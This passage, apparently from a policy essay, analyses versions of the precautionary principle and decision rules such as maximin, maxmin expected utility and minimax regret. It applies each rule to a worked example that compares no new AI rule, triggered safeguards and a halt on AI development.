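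Boyer-Kassem rejects three of the premises. The conditions assume a complete list of possible outcomes, but many writers think precaution matters most when the list is incomplete, as it was before anyone knew that refrigerants could damage the ozone layer. The Archimedean condition, which Peterson introduced for this proof, assumes that a better chance of an ordinary benefit can always make up for a slightly higher chance of catastrophe, which people who believe in precaution usually deny. The precaution condition depends only on the most likely fatal outcome of each act, so it would rank an act with a 15% chance of each of three disasters above an act with a 20% chance of one.

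These replies seem strong enough to answer the charge that the principle is incoherent. They don't make it useful, and Boyer-Kassem does not defend any particular version. In the running example, Peterson's precaution condition favours a halt if "fatal" means a score of 10 or less and the chance of losing control, q, is more than negligible. Someone who accepts the same condition but counts a score of 40 as fatal gets no such answer, because a halt then leads to a fatal outcome for certain.

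### Filling in the blanks

The philosopher Neil Manson's *Formulating the Precautionary Principle* (2002) helps explain why one principle can lead to so many policies. Manson showed that versions of the principle share three parts. A damage condition states what kind of harm counts, a knowledge condition states how much people must know about the link between the activity and the harm, and a remedy states what to do when both conditions hold. Filling in these parts differently produces different principles.

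| Version | Damage condition | Knowledge condition | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| World Charter for Nature | Adverse effects on nature | Effects not fully understood | Do not proceed |
| Rio Declaration | Serious or irreversible | Less than full certainty | Do not postpone cost-effective measures |
| Wingspread | Any harm to health or the environment | Causal link not fully established | "Precautionary measures" |
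| Triggered safeguards | A named danger from a model | The model fails test T | Stop deployment until safeguard S works |

Only the last row is a fully specific rule. The Charter has a definite remedy, but an official would have to decide what "fully understood" means. The Wingspread Statement leaves the remedy open. The structure is useful for finding what a proposal leaves out, but it doesn't help choose what to put there.

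A careless choice also brings back Sunstein's problem. Manson examined a "catastrophe principle" whose knowledge condition is so weak that the bare possibility of catastrophe is enough to require the remedy. But the remedy might lead to a catastrophe as well. For instance, a halt in one country could conceivably let a hostile government get ahead and start a war. The objection resembles a famous reply to Pascal's wager, the argument that one should believe in God because the stakes are infinite. The reply is that there are many possible gods, and some might punish belief. To avoid the objection, the principle must require more than bare possibility, and what it recommends then depends on how much more it requires.

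The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* adds that not every version of the principle is meant for choosing an action. Some are about how much evidence to require, and others are about procedure, including who has to prove what.

Noah Sachs, an American law professor, defends the strong principle as a rule about proof. In *Rescuing the Strong Precautionary Principle from Its Critics* (2011) he defines it as a presumption in favour of regulating serious threats, which the proponent of the activity can overcome. American law already works this way for medicines, since a company cannot sell a new drug until it has satisfied the Food and Drug Administration. For chemicals, by contrast, the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 made the Environmental Protection Agency prove "unreasonable risk", and Sachs blames this for crippling the agency. He proposed a licensing system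 in which manufacturers would have to show that their products do not pose significant risks. (Congress amended the act in 2016, and the agency must now reach a finding on each new chemical before it goes on sale.)

This answers much of the paralysis objection, because a presumption that companies can overcome doesn't forbid everything. Sachs points out that legislators could let companies overcome it by proving that benefits outweigh costs. The presumption also produces a specific rule, that a company may not sell its product until the agency has approved it. Sachs concedes that the principle shouldn't govern every risk, so someone still has to decide where it applies.

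The regulator must still decide how much proof to demand. Kaivanto notes that a ban until science shows that no damage will occur requires a probability of 100%, which is more than American courts need to convict a murderer. Nobody could meet that standard for an AI model. Suppose instead that a developer had to show that the chance of losing control was below 1%, and that the regulator accepted forecasters' estimates. The model would pass if the regulator used the superforecasters' figure of 0.38% for extinction from AI, but fail if it used the experts' 3%. The law would be clear about who had to prove what, but the result would still depend on whose estimate the agency believed.

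A regulator can use proportionality, which the Commission put first on its list, to single out a policy only after politicians have chosen the level of protection. A measure is disproportionate if another gives that level of protection with a smaller loss. If a government wants protection only against dangers that safeguards can fix, triggered safeguards provide it. They score 80 if AI poses such dangers and lose 10 points if AI turns out benign. A halt loses 60, so it is disproportionate. If the government also wants protection against uncontrollable AI, triggered safeguards fail because they score only 5 in that case, and a halt is the only policy in the table that qualifies.

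Sprenger (2012), in *Environmental Risk Analysis*, argues that a decision rule alone cannot capture precaution, because precaution also applies to how scientists build and use their models. He wants both the science and the policy to be robust. Roughly, the findings should hold up under different modelling assumptions, and the policy should do tolerably well even if some of those assumptions are wrong. By this test, the case for triggered safeguards over no new rule is only partly robust, because it depends much more on the chance of a danger that safeguards can fix than on q. Whether to call it robust depends on how seriously one takes people who put that chance below about one in eight.

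### The virginiamycin ban

Regulators have made specific rules on precautionary grounds. Farmers used to feed virginiamycin, an antibiotic, to healthy animals to make them grow faster. Some scientists feared that bacteria in the animals would become resistant and pass the resistance on to bacteria in people, so that related drugs would stop working in hospitals. Denmark banned the additive in January 1998. The EU's scientific committee on animal nutrition reviewed the Danish evidence and found no immediate risk to public health in Denmark. In December the Council of the EU still withdrew the authorisation of virginiamycin and three other antibiotics, and Pfizer, which made virginiamycin, sued.

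The Court of First Instance upheld the ban in September 2002, in *Pfizer Animal Health v Council* (case T-13/99), and set out what evidence a precautionary measure needs. The institutions did not have to prove that the risk was real or wait until people fell ill, but they could not act on a purely hypothetical risk. They had to carry out as thorough a scientific assessment as the circumstances allowed, using independent and transparent expert advice, and the data available at the time had to adequately support the existence of the risk. They could depart from their own committee's opinion only if they gave reasons of at least the same scientific standard. The court added that the institutions could not demand "zero risk", since nobody can prove it, and that choosing the acceptable level of risk was their job. It then checked only for manifest errors and found none.

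The result was a specific rule, with a named substance, a prohibited use and a 1999 deadline, but the precautionary principle alone did not determine it. The remedy was obvious because the question was about one additive. Scientists understood much of the mechanism by which resistance spreads. The benefit at stake was faster growth in livestock, and farmers had other ways to raise animals. Few AI policies meet these conditions. If a developer's system failed a test for a named danger, that would come fairly close to the evidence the court wanted, which strengthens the case for triggered safeguards. A halt would have to rest on forecasts about systems that nobody has built, and judges might well call those forecasts hypothetical.

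In *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health*, Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner (2007) examined how often precaution turns out to be unnecessary. They searched the literature and interviewed experts for cases in which regulators had allegedly acted against a minor or nonexistent risk. They found 88 but accepted only four as false alarms: the American swine flu scare of 1976, the southern corn leaf blight, the sweetener saccharin, and food irradiation as a danger to consumers. In the other 84, they judged that the risk was real or still in dispute, that nobody had regulated it, or that critics had defined it too narrowly or confused a false alarm with a trade-off between risks.

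This usefully corrects the idea that needless regulation is everywhere, and it complements the historical record on tobacco and climate, where delay turned out to be the mistake. But four out of 88 is not the rate at which precaution goes wrong, because the 88 are cases that somebody complained about and nobody knows the total number of regulations. The review doesn't count cases still in dispute as false alarms, although some may turn out to be. If regulators keep a product off the market, the research that would clear it may never be done. Setting trade-offs aside also leaves out the harm that Sunstein worries about most, when a rule addresses a real risk but makes another one worse.

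### Precaution applied to AI

Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, argue that international law already obliges states to regulate the risk of human extinction from AI. They note that many treaties contain the precautionary principle and that it has spread from the environment to public health, and they infer that it is a general principle of international law covering any serious and uncertain threat to human life. Extinction is irreversible, and experts disagree about its likelihood, so the conditions in the Rio wording are met. In 2011 the seabed chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea held that states must act with due diligence where there are "plausible indications of potential risks". Druzin et al. also read the right to life in human rights treaties as requiring states to protect people from private companies as well as officials.

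The weakest step is inferring that precaution is a general principle of international law. Geistfeld notes in *Implementing the Precautionary Principle* (2001) that the EU has long held this view, but a World Trade Organization panel observed in 2006 that no international court had authoritatively endorsed it. Druzin and colleagues want AI developers to have to prove safety before release, but they admit that this reversal of the burden of proof lacks enough international support. In 2010 the International Court of Justice declined to read such a reversal into a river treaty between Argentina and Uruguay.

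Even if the whole argument is right, it gives states only a general duty to be diligent, regulate and cooperate with each other. In the running example, this duty probably rules out "no new rule", which general caution does not, but triggered safeguards and a halt would both comply. Only the proposal to keep AI products off the market until people fully understand their potential effects would be stricter, and read literally it would block nearly every AI product.

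Some critics of AI precaution object to the duty to take precautions itself. The legal scholar John McGinnis, whom Druzin and colleagues quote, contrasts the certain benefits of AI with existential risks on which there is no consensus, and would postpone regulation until regulators know more. Castro and McLaughlin of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, an American think tank, want an "innovation principle" instead, so that speculative concerns do not hold back concrete benefits. The American Enterprise Institute's *The Precautionary Principle, Safety Regulation, and AI* (2024) argues more narrowly that sorting applications by expected risk, as precautionary rules such as the EU's AI Act do, suited older single-purpose systems but does not suit general models such as ChatGPT. The paper recommends rules for particular uses.

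The complaint about general models is serious for any rule that lists applications, but weaker against a rule that tests the model itself. McGinnis's argument has the same gap as the strong principle, but in reverse, because waiting has plausible risks too. A government that waits for consensus has set its knowledge condition very high without explaining why. Kaivanto similarly writes that the strongest form of the innovation principle is a mirror image of the strictest form of precaution.

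Kaivanto thinks that weak forms of the two principles are compatible, and builds a model to show it. A regulator can make two mistakes. One is to block a harmless innovation, and the other is to allow a harmful one. Define R as the ratio of their expected costs:

R = (chance that it is harmless × cost of wrongly blocking it) / (chance that it is harmful × cost of wrongly allowing it)

The regulator in the model also has some scientific evidence. Its quality is d′, the gap between the average test results for harmful and harmless innovations, in standard deviations. At d′ = 0 the evidence is worthless. The regulator should intervene when the test result is above a cutoff, which falls as R gets smaller. If R is small enough, practically any result would lead to intervention, so there is no point in waiting for one (the red zone). If R is large enough, no realistic result would justify intervention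 (the green zone). In between, the regulator should wait and monitor (the amber zone).

The zones depend on d′. If "practically any result" means 99% of results, Kaivanto's formulas give roughly these limits:

| Quality of evidence (d′) | Red if R is below | Green if R is above |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.2 | 0.62 | 1.6 |
| 1 | 0.06 | 17 |
| 2 | 0.001 | 770 |

The surprising feature is that poor evidence shrinks the amber zone. Waiting pays only if the results could teach the regulator something.

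Kaivanto insists that the regulator must specify the intervention before calculating R, because different interventions have different costs when they are mistaken. In the running example, the probability is 0.6 that AI is benign, 0.3 that it is dangerous but controllable, and 0.1 that control is lost. Needless safeguards cost 10 points, for an expected cost of 6. Going without safeguards costs 70 points if AI is dangerous but controllable and 5 if control is lost, for an expected cost of 21.5. R is the first expected cost divided by the second, or about 0.28. For a halt, R is 36 divided by 13, or about 2.8. With weak evidence (d′ = 0.2), the light for safeguards is red, which means imposing them now, and the light for a halt is green, which means not halting. With better evidence (d′ = 1), both are amber.

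That answer is definite and compares concrete policies, which few versions of the precautionary principle do. But it requires probabilities. Someone who puts the chance of controllable danger at 0.05 and of losing control at 0.02 gets an R of about 2.6 for safeguards, and a green light for AI without safeguards. The model turns precaution into a form of expected-cost analysis, so it has the same difficulty with deep uncertainty.

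Kaivanto acknowledges two further limits. He thinks the method can work for a particular application but not for general-purpose models, which have so many possible uses and misuses that nobody can list the relevant interventions and costs. The second limit is that opposing groups will contest every number. If people also stop trusting the science, d′ is effectively zero for them and the amber zone disappears. Each group then sees red or green according to its own estimate of the costs, so some will call for an end to all restrictions on AI and others will call for shutting it down.

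## When does guarding against the worst case pick one policy?

Kaivanto's zones help only people who can supply probabilities. Maximin does without them. A chooser who follows it compares the worst outcome of each policy and takes the policy whose worst outcome is least bad. If u(a, s) is the score of policy a in state s, that means choosing the policy a with the highest value of

minₛ u(a, s),

where minₛ stands for the lowest score in any state. The statistician Abraham Wald thought in 1950 that such a rule was reasonable when prior probabilities do not exist or the person deciding does not know them.

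In the running example, the worst score is 0 with no new rule, 5 with triggered safeguards and 40 with a halt, so maximin selects the halt. Few versions of the precautionary principle give such a definite answer, and this one needs very little information. People can disagree about whether benign AI would be worth 100 or 1,000 with no new rule. They can also disagree about the exact worst scores, because only the order of those scores matters. If the worst score with a halt were 10 instead of 40, maximin would still select the halt.

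### A disaster that only AI could avert

We can add a fourth state in which another disaster is coming, perhaps a pandemic far worse than any in history, and only advanced AI can avert it. With no new rule, developers finish the AI in time and the score is 60. Triggered safeguards delay the AI a little, which lowers the score to 55. Under a halt, nobody builds it and the score is 0.

| Policy | Benign | Dangerous but controllable | Dangerous and uncontrollable | Only AI averts another disaster | Worst score, original states | Worst score, all four states |
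|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No new rule | 100 | 10 | 0 | 60 | 0 | 0 |
| Triggered safeguards | 90 | 80 | 5 | 55 | 5 | 5 |
| Halt | 40 | 40 | 40 | 0 | 40 | 0 |

Maximin now selects triggered safeguards, whose worst score is 5, compared with 0 for each of the other two policies. The nine original scores are unchanged. Maximin ignores probabilities, so adding the other disaster changes the choice whether its chance is one in a billion or one in three.

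The new choice is easy to overturn. A supporter of a halt could point out that a world without advanced AI would still have vaccines and quarantines, and put the halt's pandemic score at 6. An informed person could defend that score, and it makes the halt the maximin policy again, by 6 to 5. Some other additions to the list, such as a large asteroid that kills everyone whatever governments decide about AI, give every policy a worst score of 0, so maximin cannot choose among them. Comparing the next-worst scores can break the tie, but the choice then depends again on the disputed pandemic score.

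Evidence also has almost no effect on a maximin choice. In the original table, a study that cut q, the chance of losing control, from 0.5 to 0.001 would make no difference, because maximin favours the halt until someone rules out the uncontrollable state entirely. The same problem arises in statistical work on choosing treatments. *Decision Theory for Treatment Choice Problems with Partial Identification* (2023) considers cases in which data can narrow the range of a treatment's possible effects but never determine the exact effect. It proves that a maximin chooser will then keep the status quo regardless of the data. The objection that maximin ignores data goes back to the statistician Leonard Savage in 1951. For AI, people would also disagree about what the status quo is. It could mean today's technology, which favours a halt, or today's pace of development, which favours no new rule.

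### Ellsberg's urns and sets of priors

Governments usually know something about the odds even when nobody can defend a single figure. Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, calls this bounded uncertainty. He imagines a terrible outcome whose probability lies between 0.02% and 0.05%. An official who followed maximin would have to eliminate it at almost any cost, just as if the upper limit were 100%. It would be better to base the decision on the range.

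The usual argument for guarding against the worst case starts from a puzzle about bets that Ellsberg (1961), in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, put to fellow economists and statisticians. Two urns each hold 100 balls, all of them red or black. One urn has 50 of each colour, and the player isn't told the mix in the other. The player picks an urn, names a colour, draws a ball and wins $100 if the colour is right. Most people don't mind which colour they bet on, but they prefer the urn with the known mix.

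No single probability of drawing black from the unknown urn explains this. Players who put it at 50% would be indifferent between the urns. Players who put it lower would have to give red more than 50%, and so would prefer to bet on red from the unknown urn. Ellsberg's subjects were not simply making a mistake, since several kept their preference after thinking it over, including Savage, whose own axioms for rational choice rule it out.

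Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, a working paper that they published in a journal in 1989, suggested an explanation. The player has too little information to form one probability for the unknown urn and keeps a set of them. A cautious player then values each bet by its lowest expected value over that set. If the chance of black could be anything from 30% to 70%, a bet on black is worth at least $30, and so is a bet on red, while either bet on the known urn is worth $50. (This treats dollars as if they measured welfare.)

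The general rule is maxmin expected utility. Let C be the set of priors, and let P(s) be the probability that a prior P gives to state s. The rule is to choose the policy a with the highest value of

min over P in C of Σₛ P(s) × u(a, s).

The sum is the policy's expected value under one prior, and the minimum is its floor, the lowest expected value that any prior in C gives it. If C contains just one prior, the rule maximises expected value. If C contains every possible prior, the rule is maximin, because for each policy some prior puts all the probability on its worst state.

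Gilboa and Schmeidler also proved that anyone whose preferences meet certain conditions chooses as if they followed this rule. Most of the conditions are standard, such as being able to compare any two options and rank them without cycles. One nonstandard condition is uncertainty aversion. Suppose a player is indifferent between betting on black and betting on red from the unknown urn. Choosing between the bets with a fair coin toss gives exactly a 50% chance of winning, whatever the urn's mix, and uncertainty aversion requires the player to like this hedge at least as much as either bet.

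Uncertainty aversion is an attitude, and rational people can lack it. A minority of Ellsberg's subjects preferred the unknown urn, and he considered them no less reasonable than the majority. The theorem also doesn't specify which priors belong in C. In theory, an observer could infer someone's set from their choices among many bets, but a government deciding on an AI policy needs the set before it chooses.

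### How wide should the set be?

In the running example, the chance of a danger that safeguards can fix stays at 0.3. No policy's expected welfare rises as q rises, so every policy has its lowest expected welfare at the highest q in the set.

| Highest q in the set | Floor, no new rule | Floor, triggered safeguards | Floor, halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 53 | 70 | 40 |
| 0.6 | 13 | 36 | 40 |

If q may reach 0.2, triggered safeguards win easily. If it may reach 0.6, the halt wins by 40 to 36. The choice changes at about 0.55, the same point as when everyone used a single probability, but now only the most pessimistic estimate counts. Once the set includes a pessimist's 0.6, estimates of 0.02 have no influence, however many there are. A regulator who put every published estimate into the set would in effect let the most worried forecaster decide. Leaving some estimates out turns the argument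 about probabilities into one about which forecasters to take seriously.

Maxmin expected utility also changes the burden of proof for triggered safeguards. Suppose that c, the chance of a danger that safeguards can fix, may be anywhere from 0.02 to 0.2, and that q may be anywhere from 0 to 0.05. The lowest expected values are then 77 for no new rule, about 84 for triggered safeguards and 40 for a halt. With ordinary expected values, people should prefer safeguards to no new rule only if they believe that c is at least about one in eight. With maxmin expected utility, it is enough that they cannot rule such a value out. This resembles the reversal of the burden of proof that Sachs defended, and it is an argument for a specific rule, though it won't persuade anyone who is confident that c is below one in eight.

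Adding a fourth state changes the choice much less here than it did under maximin. If the disaster that only AI could avert has a probability of at most 0.1, c stays at 0.3, and the added probability comes from the benign state, the value of q at which a halt becomes better moves only from about 0.55 to about 0.56. The new state matters in proportion to how likely it could be, which seems right.

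That stability requires extra information. Maxmin expected utility requires a defensible range for each probability and, because it averages the scores, a scale on which averaging them makes sense. If people disagree about what a halt would achieve, for instance because the work might move abroad, the analysis would need several tables of scores as well as several priors.

### Rawls and Gardiner on when pessimism makes sense

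The urns show that many people dislike unknown odds, but not that governments should act on the dislike. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023) distinguishes this dislike from giving more weight to worse outcomes even when everybody knows the odds, and argues that the second motive is a better foundation for the precautionary principle. Once good estimates of the odds of AI outcomes arrive, someone who merely dislikes unknown odds should relax, while someone who gives priority to the worst outcomes may still want strict rules.

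The best-known defence of maximin comes from John Rawls, the political philosopher, who asked what principles of justice people would choose if they did not know their own place in society. Rawls did not think maximin was a good rule in general. He thought it plausible when three conditions hold together:

1. The chooser cannot assign probabilities to the outcomes, or is extremely unsure of them.
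2. The chooser cares very little about gains above the minimum that maximin guarantees.
3. The other options have outcomes that the chooser can hardly accept.

In 2006 the philosopher Stephen Gardiner turned these conditions into a "core precautionary principle", under which regulators should take precautions against the worst case where the conditions hold. Sunstein retells Gardiner's illustration, in which option A brings either $100 or a bullet and option B brings either $50 or a slap on the wrist. If nobody can say how likely each result is, B is clearly the sensible choice, because an extra $50 is not worth the chance of a bullet.

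Gardiner adds that only realistic threats count. Hopster, who defends a version of the precautionary principle for climate policy, reports that all scholars of the subject seem to agree only on this point. The condition would keep one-in-a-billion disasters off the list of states, but it also brings probabilities back in because, as Sunstein notes, people who dismiss a threat as unrealistic must already have some idea of how likely it is. Supporters of a halt could argue that the fourth state is unrealistic because it requires three unlikely things together: a disaster on that scale, an AI that would have averted it, and nothing else that could. Their opponents could reply that losing control of AI also requires several unproven steps. Maximin can't compare how realistic the two threats are, since it treats each state as either on the list or off it.

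Gardiner thought climate change met the conditions because the climate system is too complex for reliable probabilities, the damage could be catastrophic, and the cost of stabilising emissions, though large, is manageable for the world economy. Sunstein disputes the last point, arguing that eliminating the worst case would require huge immediate cuts in emissions, which would raise energy prices, unemployment and poverty. Gardiner's other example was genetically modified crops, and the political theorist Jon Elster made a similar case against nuclear power in 1983. Sunstein finds both badly out of date. They are a warning for anyone applying maximin to a new technology, because a worst case that looks realistic at the time can seem much less so within a few decades.

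Critics have also denied that precaution has a core. *There is no core to precaution* (2009) argues that a handful of practices from navigation together match people's intuitions about precaution better than Gardiner's principle does, and that nobody can rank such practices by strength.

In the running example, the halt guarantees 40, while triggered safeguards would bring 90 if safeguards work and 80 if they are unnecessary. Rawls's second condition holds only if people should care little about getting more than the guaranteed 40. Someone who thinks life without more capable AI is good enough can accept that, but someone with a disease that AI might cure will not. Bostrom's timing model strongly supports the patient's view because it counts ordinary deaths from old age as a harm of waiting. Whether the condition holds therefore depends on a disagreement about values, which neither better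 forecasts nor a larger set of priors would settle.

Sunstein calls the argument close to trivial when the conditions hold. If people can remove an uncertain risk of catastrophe for $1, of course they should pay. Laws that people fight over usually cost much more.

### Sunstein's conditions

Sunstein criticised the strong precautionary principle as paralysing, but in *Reconstructing the Precautionary Principle* (2005) he proposed an "Anti-Catastrophe Principle" for catastrophic risks to which nobody can assign probabilities. He suggested that regulators facing such risks might do best to follow maximin, identifying the worst cases and eliminating the worst of them. He has since called this a Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle.

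By 2020 he was much cooler about maximin. Sunstein (2020), in *Maximin*, called it "a terrible idea" for regulatory policy in general, which the published abstract of *Maximin* softened to "not a good idea". He found the rule attractive in four kinds of case:

1. The worst cases are very bad and not improbable.
2. The worst cases are highly improbable, but so bad that eliminating them is worth the cost even in terms of expected value.
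3. Regulators face Knightian uncertainty and cannot assign probabilities.
4. The probability distribution may have fat tails.

Maximin adds much to ordinary cost-benefit analysis only under Knightian uncertainty. If the worst case is likely enough or bad enough for cost-benefit analysis to favor eliminating it, maximin leads to the same choice. A claim that a risk has fat tails is also a claim about probabilities, though it is hard to check. Even for fat tails and Knightian uncertainty, Sunstein warned of difficulties with maximin when removing a danger would be very expensive or would eliminate very large gains.

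Phillips-Robins, among others, argues that every choice implies a probability. Sunstein replies that the same is true of his two Labradors' choices, and the dogs still face uncertainty. He gives more weight to the objection that pure Knightian uncertainty is rare. Regulators can usually defend some range of probabilities, such as 1% to 5%, which is a reason to use maxmin expected utility, or something like it, instead of plain maximin.

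For the cases that remain, Sunstein suggests asking how bad the worst case is compared with the other bad outcomes, and what one loses by following maximin. Both questions can be answered without probabilities. Suppose allowing a new technology would bring $2 billion a year at best and lose $10 million at worst, compared with a ban. Maximin requires the ban, which is a poor choice if society can easily absorb a $10 million loss. In that case, Sunstein would let regulators consider the best cases instead.

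The answers for AI depend on the scores. Choosing a halt over triggered safeguards gains 35 points in the uncontrollable state but loses 50 in the benign state and 40 in the controllable one, so the loss is large and the halt looks hard to justify. If losing control scores −1,000 under safeguards, the halt gains 1,040 points in that state and still loses only 50 or 40 in the others. People who reject every estimate of q can still make this rough comparison, but they have to say how much worse extinction is than a forgone cure. Sunstein concedes that his approach fails when nobody can make such comparisons.

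He also warns that regulators may eliminate "miracles", outcomes with a low or unknown probability and an extraordinarily high payoff. In *Regulating Best-Case Scenarios*, Rowell (2020) calls outcomes that make people much wealthier and healthier "wonders", and contrasts them with catastrophes, which make people poorer and sicker. Maximin gives miracles no weight. If the score for benign AI rose from 100 to a million, the halt would still rank first, because the worst scores would be the same.

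A lost miracle is different from the fourth state. If a halt prevents AI from doubling everybody's income, people stay at 40, but if it prevents AI from stopping a plague, they end up at 0. Under maximin, only the plague counts against a halt. Many real benefits of AI could be described either way. Millions of people die of cancer every year, and one could call a cure a miracle that the world would miss or call the deaths a catastrophe that a halt would fail to prevent. The maximin choice may depend on which description goes into the table, even though the facts are the same.

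Maximin also doesn't help a society divide a limited budget among hazards. Sunstein imagines a society that faces many potentially catastrophic hazards of unknown probability, and an equal number of lesser ones whose probabilities run from 1% to 90%. Eliminating any hazard is expensive. If the society follows maximin and spends heavily on even one of the possible catastrophes, it may have nothing left to deal with a very bad outcome that has a 90% chance of happening. A government worried about AI, engineered pandemics and nuclear war could easily end up in this position.

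Sunstein concludes that it is reasonable to take "strong protective measures" when the probability of a genuine catastrophe is unknown and waiting to learn more would be imprudent. He names AI as a possible case, and adds that decision theory cannot specify the judgement regulators have to make. His advice rules out the option of adding no new rule, but it gives no basis for choosing between triggered safeguards and a halt, since both are strong protective measures.

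### Does AI meet the conditions?

Tokson calls AI a prime example of a technology that suits a maximin strategy. He notes that the path of its development is uncertain and cites a survey in which a majority of AI experts put the probability of human extinction or something equivalent at 10% or more. He concludes that meaningful regulation is better than leaving AI alone or waiting to see, and he describes SB 1047 as a small step in the right direction.

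AI plainly meets Rawls's condition about unacceptable outcomes, but the condition about missing probabilities is harder for Tokson to use. He needs the estimates to be good enough to show that the risk is more than trivial, yet too poor to support a cost-benefit analysis. He also argues that forecasters can estimate the steps towards extinction and multiply them. Both claims can be true if the evidence supports a wide range of probabilities, but then plain maximin is the wrong rule. Suppose the range is 0.0025 to 0.225, as worked out earlier for his three steps. With c at 0.3, maxmin expected utility gives triggered safeguards a floor of about 68, against about 50 for no new rule and 40 for a halt. This is a good argument for the kind of regulation Tokson wants, and it doesn't rely on maximin.

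Tokson offers no argument for Rawls's remaining condition, that the chooser cares little for further gains. He accepts that regulation could be unjustified if policymakers estimate that the AI benefits it would impede outweigh the harms, and anyone who takes that possibility seriously cares about the gains.

His policy conclusion does not follow from maximin either. With the original three states, a regulator choosing only between no new rule and triggered safeguards should choose the safeguards, because their worst-case payoff is 5 rather than 0. If a halt is also an option, maximin selects the halt, which goes far beyond SB 1047. So the argument favours moderate regulation only if someone has already ruled out a halt.

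Tokson also writes that regulation is justified if it reduces a meaningful catastrophic risk. Reducing a risk usually means making a disaster less likely, but likelihood doesn't matter under maximin. If a safety test halved the chance of extinction, extinction would still be the worst outcome, so the test would rank no better than doing nothing. The lower chance would count in the test's favor in an expected-value calculation, and also under maxmin expected utility if it reduced the highest estimate of extinction risk in the set.

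Arbel, Tokson and Lin (2024), in *Systemic Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, make the case at greater length and want governments to regulate AI as a technology as well as in its particular applications. Arbel's summary of the article describes the approach as precautionary, "possibly using a maximin strategy", with licensing and review before release. Licensing can be a specific rule if the law says what a developer must show to get a licence, but maximin does not supply that standard. Arbel and colleagues combine advance oversight with other measures, including lawsuits. They chose this combination on many grounds, and worst-case reasoning explains only why they want to act early.

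Opponents of a halt can also use worst-case reasoning. If the disaster that only AI could avert is realistic enough to include, a halt scores 0 there and maximin no longer favours it. Rawls's conditions for using maximin then fail too, because no policy guarantees an acceptable minimum. Triggered safeguards come out ahead under maximin only because their worst score is 5 rather than 0. Both scores represent catastrophes, and few people would want to base a law on the difference. The best argument for triggered safeguards is that they score 80 against 10 when AI is dangerous but controllable, but the maximin comparison doesn't include those scores.

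## Does minimising regret give better guidance?

Unlike maximin, minimax regret looks at every state and asks how far each policy falls short of what was possible there. The regret of policy a in state s is

(highest u(b, s) of any available policy b) − u(a, s),

and minimax regret selects the policy whose largest regret is smallest. Savage proposed it in *The Theory of Statistical Decision* (1951), a review of the book in which Wald had studied maximin. Savage thought it too pessimistic to judge a policy only by the states in which it does worst.

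In the running example, the best available scores are 100 if AI is benign, 80 if it is dangerous but controllable, and 40 if it is uncontrollable. A policy's regret in each case is the best available score minus the policy's own score.

| Policy | Benign | Dangerous but controllable | Dangerous and uncontrollable | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No new rule | 0 | 70 | 40 | 70 |
| Triggered safeguards | 10 | 0 | 35 | 35 |
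| Halt | 60 | 40 | 0 | 60 |

Triggered safeguards have by far the lowest maximum regret. Adding the state in which only AI can avert another disaster reversed the maximin choice, but it doesn't change this result. The policies score 60, 55 and 0 in that state, so their regrets are 0, 5 and 60, and no policy's maximum regret changes. Adding an asteroid that kills everyone whatever governments do about AI has no effect either, because every policy has zero regret in that state.

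Triggered safeguards still have the smallest maximum regret under other changes that an informed critic might want, such as deleting any one of the three states. If a critic expects companies to cheat on the tests and cuts the safeguards' score in the controllable state from 80 to 20, the safeguards' maximum regret is 35, compared with 40 for no new rule and 60 for a halt.

But minimax regret depends on the sizes of the gaps between scores, because it subtracts one score from another, whereas maximin needed only their order. Suppose that triggered safeguards score lower than 5 if control is lost. Once that score falls below −20, their regret in that state exceeds the 60 points that a halt gives up if AI is benign, so minimax regret favours the halt. At −1,000, the score used earlier for extinction, the maximum regret is 1,040 for the safeguards and 60 for the halt. Minimax regret then favours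 the halt even if nobody thinks the uncontrollable state has more than a one-in-a-million chance.

Minimax regret, unlike maximin, also makes regulators weigh Sunstein's miracles against the catastrophes. If benign AI were worth 2,000 with no new rule and 1,990 with triggered safeguards, a halt would have a regret of 1,960, and minimax regret would again favour safeguards, even with extinction at −1,000. When the scores on both sides are extreme, the choice between a halt and safeguards depends on whether the best future one might miss is further from the halt's score of 40 than the worst future one might cause.

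### Manski's case for regret

The economist Charles Manski has done the most to bring minimax regret into public policy. *Credible Social Planning Under Uncertainty* (Manski, 2023) begins by criticising policy analysts for often expressing far more certainty than they have. In 2010 the Congressional Budget Office, which estimates the cost of American legislation, forecast that President Obama's health reform would cut federal deficits by $138 billion over ten years, and gave no range around the figure. Research on the death penalty has a related problem. Manski and Pepper used murder rates from 1975, when no American state could execute anyone, and from 1977, when 32 states had death penalty laws. The change in those 32 states between the two years suggests that the laws cut murders by 0.6 per 100,000 people. Comparing them with the other states in 1977 suggests an increase of 2.8, and comparing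 the trends in the two groups suggests an increase of 0.5. Each estimate is right if its own assumption is right, and we can't tell from the data which assumption is.

A planner who admits this has a list of possible states and no probabilities for them. Manski prefers minimax regret to maximin in that situation because the largest regret measures how far a policy can fall short of what a planner who knew the true state would have achieved. The two rules would agree if the best achievable welfare were the same in every state, but in the running example it varies from 40 to 100, and they disagree.

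Planners who can defend a range of probabilities can combine it with regret. They calculate each policy's average regret under every prior in the set, then choose the policy whose largest average is smallest. Suppose the chance of a danger that safeguards can fix is 0.3, and the chance of losing control, q, may be anywhere from 0.02 to 0.6. The largest average regret is 22 for triggered safeguards, 45 for no new rule and about 53 for a halt, so they would choose triggered safeguards. Under maxmin expected utility, the choice was a halt when q could reach 0.6. With regret, the low end of the range, 0.02, matters as well, because a halt wastes the most there.

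Manski also shows that minimax regret can favour giving different people different treatments. Suppose that usual hospital care scores 50 and a new AI diagnostic tool might score anything from 30 to 80. Giving the tool to everyone risks a regret of 20, and giving it to nobody risks 30. Under minimax regret, the share of patients who should get the tool is the largest loss from withholding it divided by the sum of the two largest losses, or 30 / (20 + 30) = 60%. The largest regret is then 12, whether the tool scores 30 or 80. If hospitals pick the 60% at random, they also learn how good the tool is. Minimax regret therefore supplies the number in a specific rule, which is to give the tool to a random 60% of patients.

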